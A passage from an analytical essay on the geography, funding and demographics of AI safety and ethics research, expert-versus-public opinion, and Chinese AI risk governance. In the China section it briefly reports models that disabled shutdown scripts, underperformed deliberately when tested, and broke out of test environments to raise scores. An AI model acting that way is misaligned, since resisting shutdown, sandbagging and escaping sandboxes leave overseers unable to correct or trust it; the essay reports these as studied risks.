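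For a narrower count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, with fairness as a separate category. The post doesn't sort these papers by country, but it does identify the organisations behind them. The three that led the most papers were MATS, a fellowship programme in Berkeley that also operates in London (48 papers), Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind, headquartered in London (42). Mila's figure is probably too high, since the model gave it credit for some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored.

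About 600 of the papers had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on the researchers' list. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The specialist safety organisations, most of them American or British, are publishing more each year but make up a shrinking share of the field. However, conference counts miss reports and blog posts, a larger share of which may come from these organisations.

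### AI ethics: guidelines, participants and papers

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 sets of principles from companies, governments and other bodies. The United States produced about a quarter of them, and the United States and Britain together produced 34. African and South American countries appeared only through international organisations. The researchers searched only in European languages they could read, so they would have missed an untranslated Korean guideline. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) expanded the collection to 200 documents, and about two-thirds still came from North America and Western Europe. These reviews are better evidence about who writes principles than about who does research, because a guideline can come from a ministry or a company's legal department.

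Septiandri and colleagues measured whom researchers study by examining all 416 papers from the 2018 to 2022 editions of FAccT, the fairness conference. They found that 226 used a dataset. They excluded those with no human participants or with missing information about the participants' number or country, and based their main findings on the remaining 128. To classify countries as Western, they used the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations, so Japan and South Korea count as non-Western despite being rich democracies.

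They also compared each country's presence in the research with its population:

papers ratio = share of papers with participants from the country ÷ country's share of world population

A ratio of 1 means a country appears in proportion to its population. Since 63% of the papers had only American participants and the United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, its ratio is at least 0.63 ÷ 0.042, or 15.

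By another of Septiandri and colleagues' measures, Americans made up 93.6% of all participants. This figure is less informative because they counted the people in a dataset again each time a paper used it. A German credit dataset with 1,000 people appeared in 13 papers, so it added 13,000 participants. They also counted several large datasets of American census and criminal records repeatedly. An interview study of 20 people in Nairobi would barely affect the total.

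Researchers also tend to study people nearby. An earlier analysis of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, found that 81% of papers studied participants from the same country as the authors' institution. At FAccT, samples were more diverse only when researchers collected their own data by interviewing or surveying local people. Computing research can draw on broader samples, however. A 2024 study by some of the same researchers found that 37% of papers at a social media conference relied solely on Western data, compared with 84% at FAccT.

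More recent paper counts suggest that the United States may have lost its lead. Stanford HAI used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences, including FAccT. The number with American authors fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the number with Chinese authors rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall.

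China's rise is believable, but the American fall is suspicious. The number of American papers fell by exactly half in a single year, from 788 to 394, while the total number of papers grew by 19%. A change in how authors' institutions were recorded seems at least as likely as a real decline in American research. The combined count for the two years, 1,182 American papers and 1,134 Chinese ones, is probably a better guide than either year alone.

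"Responsible AI" is also broader than AI ethics. Security and safety was the largest topic in 2025, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias with 462. Stanford HAI doesn't break down the topics by country, so China could lead in protecting models from attack while the United States still leads in fairness.

### People

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that only about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research and 500 did other work such as policy. The estimate depends on how much of each organisation's work counts as safety. An employee of CFI, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, commented that the post counted 25 people there, although perhaps a quarter of CFI's work concerned the governance of highly advanced AI. If this is true of other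 university centres, head counts will exaggerate the number of safety researchers in countries where universities do much of the work.

The United States had 220,520 AI researchers of all kinds in 2025, about 42% of the total for the 21 countries that Stanford HAI lists. India had 50,460, Germany 48,520, Britain 34,370 and Canada 31,450. The figures come from Zeki, a company that identifies authors and inventors from their papers, datasets and models. They exclude China, so the true American share is lower. Relative to population, the United States has fewer AI researchers than Switzerland, Singapore or Canada.

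Many AI researchers in the United States come from elsewhere. *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone grew up, but counting the Chinese students who go to American universities at 18 would make the foreign-born share even higher. The same may not be true of AI safety, which recruits partly through English-language forums and fellowships. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of safety researchers.

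More AI authors and inventors still move to the United States than leave it, but Stanford HAI finds that the net gain in 2025 was about 92% below its 2022 peak. If this continues, the share of researchers at American institutions who are American will gradually rise, even if the number of papers from those institutions stays the same.

### Money

Philanthropic money for AI safety comes overwhelmingly from one American foundation. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 120 papers that credited funding from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The next two funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

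Those 120 papers are about 5% of the safety papers in the count, so most conference research on AI safety doesn't visibly depend on this money. But acknowledgements miss some of its influence. A foundation can pay for the office, training programme or salary that brought someone into the field, and that person's later papers may not mention it. Acknowledgements also don't show how much money went to each country. An American foundation can pay for work in Oxford, and an author in California may have a grant from the British government.

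Government funding is less concentrated in the United States. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which now reports more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed the corresponding American institute up to $10 million for 2024. These sums cover only government institutes, not university grants. AI companies may well spend more on safety than all the grants combined, but they don't publish comparable figures.

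The Next Web (2026) reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, including $218 billion in California, and $12.4 billion in China. This money is for building and selling AI, so it doesn't measure research on risk, though it also pays for the companies' safety teams.

### Frontier models

American institutions produced 50 of the 95 notable AI models in 2025, or about 53%. China produced 30, South Korea 5, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong one each. Stanford HAI took these figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects models by hand for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it belongs to an institution there, so one model can count for several countries.

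Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, and in the revised data the number of new models fell in every major region. The Next Web reports that China's count doubled from 15 the year before, but it appears to have taken the 15 from the previous year's report.

Four companies with headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area released 43 of the 95 models: OpenAI 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. Google's total includes DeepMind's models, so Britain's count of one model understates how much of this work takes place in London.

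The location of developers matters for research on risk because outsiders can study only what a company releases. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. An academic in São Paulo can pay for access to a finished chatbot and test it, but she can't check how the company trained it or examine unreleased versions. A safety researcher inside the company often can. The concentration of models in a few companies therefore gives their staff, whatever their nationality, a large advantage on some questions.

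### How the field formed where it did

The specialist AI safety community began with a few people in California and Oxford. In 2000, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, which later moved to the Bay Area and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The two groups read each other's work and wrote for some of the same blogs, including LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009.

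Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, took shape in Oxford around the same time. Some of its members concluded that preventing human extinction mattered more than almost anything else, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. The movement gained a large donor in California when Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, began the partnership that became Open Philanthropy.

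Open Philanthropy's early grants strengthened the places where the community already existed. It gave about $5.5 million to a new centre at Berkeley in 2016, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and about £13 million to Bostrom's institute in 2018. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the centre at Georgetown that runs ETO, the source of the main count of AI safety papers.

AI companies grew out of the same networks. DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 and found an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a Singularity Institute event in California. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, partly out of concern about the dangers of AI, and former employees founded Anthropic there in 2021. Once these companies were hiring safety researchers, it made sense for fellowships to open nearby and for ambitious students to move there.

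Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future merged into one community, and that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might find the community through a forum or an essay prize, then join a company where colleagues took the same route. Members now work in companies, universities and government, so the community's ideas spread further than its small size would suggest.

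Their study explains well how a community can keep its beliefs as it grows. It explains less well where the research happens, because forums and prizes are open to people in most countries. Money, visas and access to unreleased models more likely explain why someone in Nairobi who agrees with the forum still has to move to Berkeley to work on the problem.

Much of the early growth of AI ethics, by contrast, took place on the American East Coast. Researchers founded Data & Society in New York in 2014 and the AI Now Institute there in 2017, and the city hosted the first FAccT conference in 2018. Joy Buolamwini did her influential work on errors in commercial face analysis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. American journalists and officials also made unusually useful data public. For example, the news organisation ProPublica published records of defendants in Florida in 2016 to show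 racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Researchers everywhere could then use the records to test new methods, which helps explain why a paper from Zurich or Bangalore might study Americans.

### Does "US-centred" fit?

The table gives the newest shares for three countries. Britain's share is larger for some kinds of influence than for papers or models.

| What is counted | United States | China | Britain | Source |
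|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 4% | ETO |
| Most-cited AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 30% | 16% | 6% | ETO |
| Responsible AI papers at six conferences, 2025 | 26% | 53% | 7% | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, 2025 | 42% | not counted | 7% | Stanford HAI |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 53% | 32% | 1% | Stanford HAI |

The data in fairness research was centred on the United States at least up to 2022, and philanthropic funding and the leading models are also concentrated there. Research papers are less concentrated. Most safety articles in the broad count have no American author on record, and China is now close to or ahead of the United States in conference papers on responsible AI.

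The label "Bay Area and London" fits the organisations that concentrate on catastrophic risk, the leading American developers and the British government's institute, but it leaves out Montreal, where Mila leads nearly as many safety papers as MATS. It does not describe the wider literature, where Stanford and Berkeley together account for at most 7% of the American articles in ETO's count. Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh has more articles than either, and Tsinghua University in Beijing ranks second in the world. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly twice as many articles as Britain.

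The label "English-speaking" covers Britain, Canada and Australia as well as the United States, and it fits the organisations that wrote the early ethics guidelines and founded the safety institutes. Together, the four countries produced at most 30% of the safety articles and at most 44% of the most-cited ones. These figures are maximums because adding up the countries' shares counts some joint papers more than once. The label is a weaker guide to researchers' upbringing, because a large share of the leading researchers at American institutions studied elsewhere first.

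English is also the working language of much of the field outside those four countries. Computer scientists in Munich or Beijing who want an international audience usually write in English and submit to the same conferences as their American colleagues. ETO counts their papers toward Germany or China, but it doesn't count papers published only in Chinese, so its figures don't measure the size of any separate Chinese-language literature.

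## Does a researcher's background change the questions they ask?

In American health research and social science, scientists of different races and genders tend to study somewhat different topics. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of research on AI risk. Surveys of AI researchers have found a large regional difference in forecasts, at least in 2016, but forecasts don't show which questions researchers choose to study. AI experts also disagree sharply with the general public in their own country, so nationality alone can't explain what they work on.

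### Grant proposals in health research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own projects and keeps records of the proposals it rejects, so its records show what researchers wanted to study, including work that never reached publication. In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019) analysed 157,549 applications for one major type of NIH grant from 2011 to 2015, using software to sort them into 150 topics by their wording.

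Applications from Black scientists involved human subjects more often than those from white scientists (49.8% versus 31.8%). Of the Black scientists' applications, 37.5% fell into eight of the 150 topics, whose typical words included "disparity", "socioeconomic" and "adolescent". Eight other topics, on subjects such as cartilage and prions, had no Black applicants.

The concentration looks less dramatic when compared with other scientists' proposals. Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, reanalysed the first-time applications and found that the 15 topics that made up half of Black scientists' proposals also made up a quarter of everyone else's. That is a substantial difference, but Black scientists submitted only 2% of all applications, so other scientists wrote about 97% of the proposals on those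 topics.

Personal background may not fully explain the difference either. Black applicants were more often early in their careers and more often worked at institutions with little NIH funding. A scientist whose university can't afford a good animal laboratory has a practical reason to study patients instead. Hoppe and colleagues controlled for career stage and institution when they analysed who won grants, but not when they compared topics.

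White scientists won funding for 17.7% of their applications and Black scientists for 10.7%. Among applications that reviewers considered good enough to discuss, accounting for topic narrowed the racial gap in awards from 3.2 to 2.5 percentage points, or by about 21%. Topic made little difference earlier, when reviewers decided which applications to discuss. Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers simply preferred some topics. If so, the preference was hard to justify, because papers from the least-funded topics were typically more influential than papers from the best-funded ones.

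Lauer and colleagues, however, found that topic no longer predicted funding once they adjusted for the award rate of the NIH institute or centre assigned to each application. Reviewers discussed 47% of the applications on the 15 topics and 46% of the others, and gave the two groups similar scores. But the NIH's 24 institutes and centres fund very different shares of the applications they receive. The eye institute, where fewer than 1% of applicants were Black, funded 15.5% of first-time applications, while the institute for minority health, where 15% of applicants were Black, funded 6.2%.

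Lauer worked on both studies, and the NIH has an obvious interest in showing that its reviewers are fair, but his team published the data so that others could check it. If the team is right, a funder can reject certain questions without any reviewer being biased against them, because the funder has already decided how much money each subject gets.

### Published papers

*Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same connection in papers by 1.6 million first authors at American institutions between 2008 and 2019. The researchers inferred gender mainly from given names and race from surnames, using census data on how people with each surname identify. If 70% of people with a surname identify as Black, an author with that surname counts as 0.7 of a Black author.

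Their analysis of topics covered about 284,000 papers in the social sciences, humanities and professional fields, and 142,000 in health. Black authors wrote disproportionately about racial discrimination and African communities, Latino authors about immigrants and political identity, and Asian authors about markets and firms. Women's share of authorship was highest on subjects such as gender-based violence, families and nursing. White authors were spread more evenly across topics, which is partly to be expected because they were the largest group.

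Kozlowski and colleagues estimated that if authors over the past 40 years had matched the American population of 2010, there would have been 29% more articles on public health, 26% more on gender-based violence and 18% more on mental health.

They call this estimate coarse, and it is probably too high because it assumes that additional authors would choose the same topics as existing authors from their group. A Latina who became a sociologist when few others did may have been unusually determined to study migration, while those who follow might choose other topics, such as consumer behaviour. Surnames introduce an error in the other direction because many Black and white Americans share them, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

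These results also come from fields that study people, where a scientist's life might easily suggest a question. I expect them to apply better to research on fairness or surveillance than to the more mathematical parts of AI safety, because it is harder to see how growing up in Lagos would change someone's approach to working out what happens inside a neural network. Both studies compare groups within the United States, so they don't directly measure the effect of nationality.

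### Undone science

Some sociologists explain gaps in research more by who has power over it than by who the scientists are. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civic groups think would be useful but that nobody funds or finishes. For example, people who live beside an oil refinery may want to know what short bursts of pollution do to their lungs. The refinery has little reason to pay for that research, and the residents can't afford to. The residents already know what they want to ask, so a more diverse group of scientists would help them only if someone also paid for the work.

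Lauer and colleagues' finding about institute budgets fits this account. But the account is easy to overapply, because someone would benefit from the answer to almost any unstudied question. To show that a question went unstudied because of a lack of power, researchers need evidence that people asked for the work and failed to get it, such as a rejected proposal or an ignored petition.

### Forecasts by AI researchers from different regions

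The best-known regional difference among AI researchers comes from a 2016 survey. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of this happening within 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America gave the same chance within 74 years.

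The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. After adjusting for gender, seniority, citations and the form of the question, the North Americans' forecasts were still about 2.9 times as long as the Asians'. The regional mix was also similar among people who replied and people who didn't. But the gap varied a lot with the question, as the median forecasts for particular jobs show.

| Years from 2016 until machines could do the job | Asia | Europe | North America |
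|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All jobs | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Asians and North Americans agreed about truck drivers, and Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers sooner than Asians did. The Asian and European forecasts for all jobs are also hard to reconcile with those for AI researchers. Asian respondents expected machines to be able to do all jobs five years before they could do AI research. Forecasts this distant are probably too rough to reveal much about the respondents' worldviews.

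The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than the researchers' region did. Across all regions, researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 45 years, but not to be able to take over every occupation for 122 years, although the two questions are logically similar. Some of the 44-year regional gap could therefore come from researchers in different regions understanding "every task" differently.

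Later surveys don't settle whether the gap has lasted, because their headline forecasts pool all regions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, put the 50% date at 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round of the original series, with 2,778 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the December 2024 round, published in September 2026. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited responded, and the pooled date for machines outperforming humans at every task had moved earlier, to 2042.

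The pooled forecast is now only 18 years, so a 44-year gap between two large groups seems unlikely. But the ratio between their forecasts could be unchanged if researchers educated in Asia now expect such machines in about 12 years and those educated in North America in about 30. The organisers could easily check this by publishing the forecasts by region.

Grace and colleagues gave regional figures for forecasts but not for concern about risk, and people who expect powerful AI soon are not necessarily more worried about it. They do have more reason to study its dangers now. Yet the community specialising in catastrophic risk grew up mainly in California and Oxford. If forecasts determined research agendas, researchers educated in Asia, who expected powerful AI sooner, should have been the first to specialise in that risk.

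### How background could affect a research question

A computer scientist from Dhaka might wonder whether chatbots give garment workers bad advice about unpaid wages. There are at least five ways her background could affect whether she ever studies this.

A researcher might think of a question because of her family's work, such as jobs in garment factories. The American studies of race, gender and research topic fit this explanation, but they don't include scientists' own reasons for choosing their topics. In AI, the evidence is mostly individual stories. Joy Buolamwini, for example, began investigating face analysis after software failed to detect her own face.

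A researcher whose background leads her to ask about unpaid wages might drop the question because of her training. If she took her doctorate in a department that rewards new algorithms, she may have learned to see unpaid wages as a subject for other fields. Grace and colleagues classified people by where they took their first degree, so the regional gap they found could reflect training as much as upbringing. Comparing graduates of the same Chinese universities who stayed in China with those who moved to the United States would show whether later training and colleagues change researchers' views.

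The influence of funders and reviewers has the strongest evidence, which comes from the NIH data. For AI, the only evidence is from interviews by Radiya-Dixit and Christin, in which scholars outside the United States described pressure to present their work in terms that American funders recognise. Whoever commissions research can also set the question directly. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI scientists, economists and forecasters in spring 2026 and asked about AI's overall impact on the United States, a question that experts from other countries would also have had to answer.

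A Bangladeshi researcher outside the AI companies would lack the access to models that the companies' own staff have, so she couldn't check the training data to find out why a chatbot gets Bangladeshi labour law wrong. A Texan at a small college would have the same problem. It is unknown how much this lack of access changes the topics researchers choose.

Finally, she may find that nobody has collected Bengali wage complaints, while American court records from Florida are free to download. The best evidence that this matters is Septiandri and colleagues' finding that fairness research heavily reuses American datasets. If she uses the court records instead, she will be studying a question about Florida even though she is from Dhaka.

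A funder could test some of these explanations fairly cheaply. It could invite young researchers in several countries to submit ideas, then randomly offer some of them money to collect data and others free computing power. It could then compare how closely each group's final projects match their original ideas. The initial ideas would also show how much the researchers' interests differed before the funder offered any support.

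### AI experts and the American public

The rival view is that the culture of a profession or movement matters most. If so, AI experts should differ from other people in their country, and they do. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of American adults, expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The figures are 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. The two groups largely agree about AI's effect on elections and personal relationships.

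Nationality could still explain part of this, because many AI experts in the United States grew up elsewhere. MacroPolo found that 63% of leading researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree abroad. If the same share of these experts had done so, and 80% of that group were positive about jobs, about 61% of the American-educated experts would have to be positive to produce the overall 73%. That would still be far above the public's 23%.

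Education doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that those with postgraduate degrees worried more about job losses than those with a high school education or less. Experience with AI is a more likely explanation, since people who used AI at work every day were less worried than people who never used it.

The gap is especially wide at AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic staff. 91% of staff and 39% of adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. But in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and this link is similarly strong. So the two groups seem to disagree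 mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about what would follow.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff learned their expectations from one another. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job there, and staff may know things about unreleased models that the public doesn't. Surveying new employees in their first week and again a year later would help show whether colleagues influence their expectations. If those expectations were already that high when they arrived, colleagues could hardly be the cause.

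Experts also rank risks differently from the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk to judge 24 risks over several rounds, and they saw each other's reasoning between rounds. Of those whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe, 17 people were from Asia and two from Africa, so the panel can't be used to compare regions, but it can be compared with the American public. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* lists the risks specialists most often put in their top three.

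| Rank | Specialists in AI risk | American public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and cyberattacks (27%) | Job loss (64%) |
| 2 | Concentration of power (24%) | Dependence on AI for thinking (56%) |
| 3 | Disinformation and influence (22%) | Misinformation (52%) |

Only the rankings are comparable, because the specialists could choose just three risks, while the public could choose any number of worries from a list of 20. The specialists were also thinking about catastrophes, which makes weapons a more natural answer than lost jobs. But inequality and unemployment was one of five risks that they gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even after cost-effective precautions.

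Specialists and the public are closer in their views on rogue AI than critics of the field might expect. Americans told Anthropic that they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". Among the specialists, 46% listed AI pursuing its own goals as an area of expertise, but it wasn't among the group's five most common top concerns.

AI experts don't share a single outlook, either. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate possible effects of AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgements. The specialists in AI risk, by contrast, thought that 18 of the 24 risks they assessed each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by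 2030. That is less extreme than it sounds, because they counted anything that cost more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Even so, the two groups of experts seem to approach AI very differently, and a more obvious explanation than the countries they come from is that the study of AI risk attracts worried people.

Machine-learning researchers are divided too. In the survey that Portfolio describes, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 26% gave at least 25%. The respondents disagreed even though they had all published at the same six venues.

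## Which AI risks come first in China, Japan and Europe?

Official lists of AI risks in China, Japan and the European Union (EU) all include biased decisions, false information, leaks of personal data and insecure systems. The governments differ more in what they make compulsory. China is strictest about political content and the EU about uses of AI that could harm people's safety or rights, while Japan mostly offers voluntary guidance.

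Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions from the public and also ranks job applicants. In China, the company would have to test whether the chatbot's answers are politically acceptable. In the EU, the AI Act would class the ranking of applicants as high-risk and impose duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. In Japan, the company would rely mainly on official guidance and ordinary privacy and employment laws.

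### China's list of risks

China's fullest official list of AI risks comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in September 2024 and has published a new version every September since. The framework has no legal force, but TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of the first version, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

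The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model making things up or learning from poisoned data. Application risks come from how people use it, such as giving an AI agent too much access to a company's files. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

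TC260's list of AI risks has grown quickly. Sheehan and Singer found only a brief, vague reference to employment in the first version, next to fertility and education. In the 2025 version, TC260 predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. It also added the risks that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that criminals could adapt open models, which anyone can download and modify. The 2026 version gives robots and AI agents their own categories.

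Much of the new material would be familiar to a safety researcher in California. TC260 describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did badly when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports, so they show that Chinese officials follow the same research as their American counterparts, but not that Chinese laboratories found the problems independently.

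TC260's list also differs from the American debate by including export controls as an inherent safety risk, because "individual countries" could use them to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The phrase clearly refers to the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, finds further differences, including threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

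Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a safety research organisation in Beijing and Singapore, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. OhmyNews draws a sharper contrast, concluding that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. This oversimplifies the difference, since the Chinese framework covers both fears and American officials also treat AI as a matter of national security.

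### What China enforces

China's binding rules are a better guide to its government's priorities than a list of several dozen risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main reason for these rules has been to control politically sensitive content. Concerns about privacy, discrimination and employment have had less influence.

A technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024 lists 31 chatbot risks in five groups. The first group has eight risks and covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system or damaging the country's image. It also covers terrorism and pornography, which American companies try to block too. The second group covers nine forms of discrimination, including discrimination by region, occupation and health.

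Developers have to write at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The required minimum is therefore

(8 + 9) × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions

About 35% of the questions concern core socialist values and another 40% concern discrimination. Developers can distribute the rest as they like. At least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable.

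A chatbot can't pass by refusing to talk about politics. Developers also need a set of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. This requirement is evidently meant to get chatbots to discuss these subjects in an approved way.

Chinese debates differ from English-language ones partly because the Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". It covers both a chatbot that insults the Communist Party and an agent that breaks out of a test. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that talk of shared safety goals can hide this range of meanings, since parts of the Chinese state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Chinese safety tests treat criticism of the political system as a hazard, whereas a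 researcher in Berlin might regard censoring it as the harm.

Content control does not always take priority in China, though. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that the final version of China's 2023 rules on generative AI was less restrictive than the draft. By then, the government wanted AI to help the economy recover from the COVID-19 lockdowns. TC260 now calls innovation the first priority.

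### Chinese research on loss of control

Chinese scientists study many of the problems that the American safety community considers most important. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models over the preceding six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. Topics included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Singer and colleagues cite as an example SALAD-Bench, a Chinese set of tests covering weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

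Concordia's figure of fifteen papers a month is small. ETO's much broader count averaged about 94 Chinese articles a month between 2019 and 2024. Concordia's figure is also more than two years old, and Concordia released its 2026 edition in July.

Concordia now tests models as well as counting papers. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia is part of the international safety community and wants China to take these dangers seriously, so it isn't neutral about how much attention they deserve.

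Chinese institutions seem to recognise loss of control as a risk but consider it less urgent than American safety organisations do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted that humans could lose control of human-level AI, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, Concordia's newsletter was reporting that China's internet regulator had identified loss of control as a risk.

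In China, "loss of control" can also refer to more ordinary failures. A government policy from May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. This could include an agent deleting the wrong files. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that a report on agents from the standards body deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, though some of the report's measures suggest concern about losing human control. Counting how often officials use the phrase would therefore exaggerate how much they worry about catastrophe.

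### How Chinese scientists set up a national safety body

In February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a summit in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents to reconstruct how this happened.

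A small group of Chinese scientists began worrying about catastrophic risk in the late 2010s. In 2021, a committee chaired by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, published ethical norms that called for keeping AI under human control. In 2023, Chinese academics signed an international statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and China joined the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes there, which gave Chinese experts a model to copy.

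Support for a Chinese institute grew at a Beijing conference in June 2024. A month later, the Communist Party leadership set the goal of an AI safety supervision system, without saying which risks it meant. Several groups then competed to become the institute, and some put up websites claiming to represent it. The solution was a network that included most of the main contenders, so the government didn't have to choose one of them.

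The experts were probably sincere. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". But Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supported the association mostly to get a seat in international discussions.

The association's design fits that explanation. As of June 2025, its website was only in English, and it seemed to have no dedicated staff or budget. The British institute, by comparison, had about £50 million a year. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Some of its member organisations test models, but the association doesn't.

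Singer and colleagues suggested judging the association's influence by what happened at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, and the organisers released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had already gone somewhat further by signing safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. These were a domestic version of the commitments that developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

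### Europe: from risky uses to risky models

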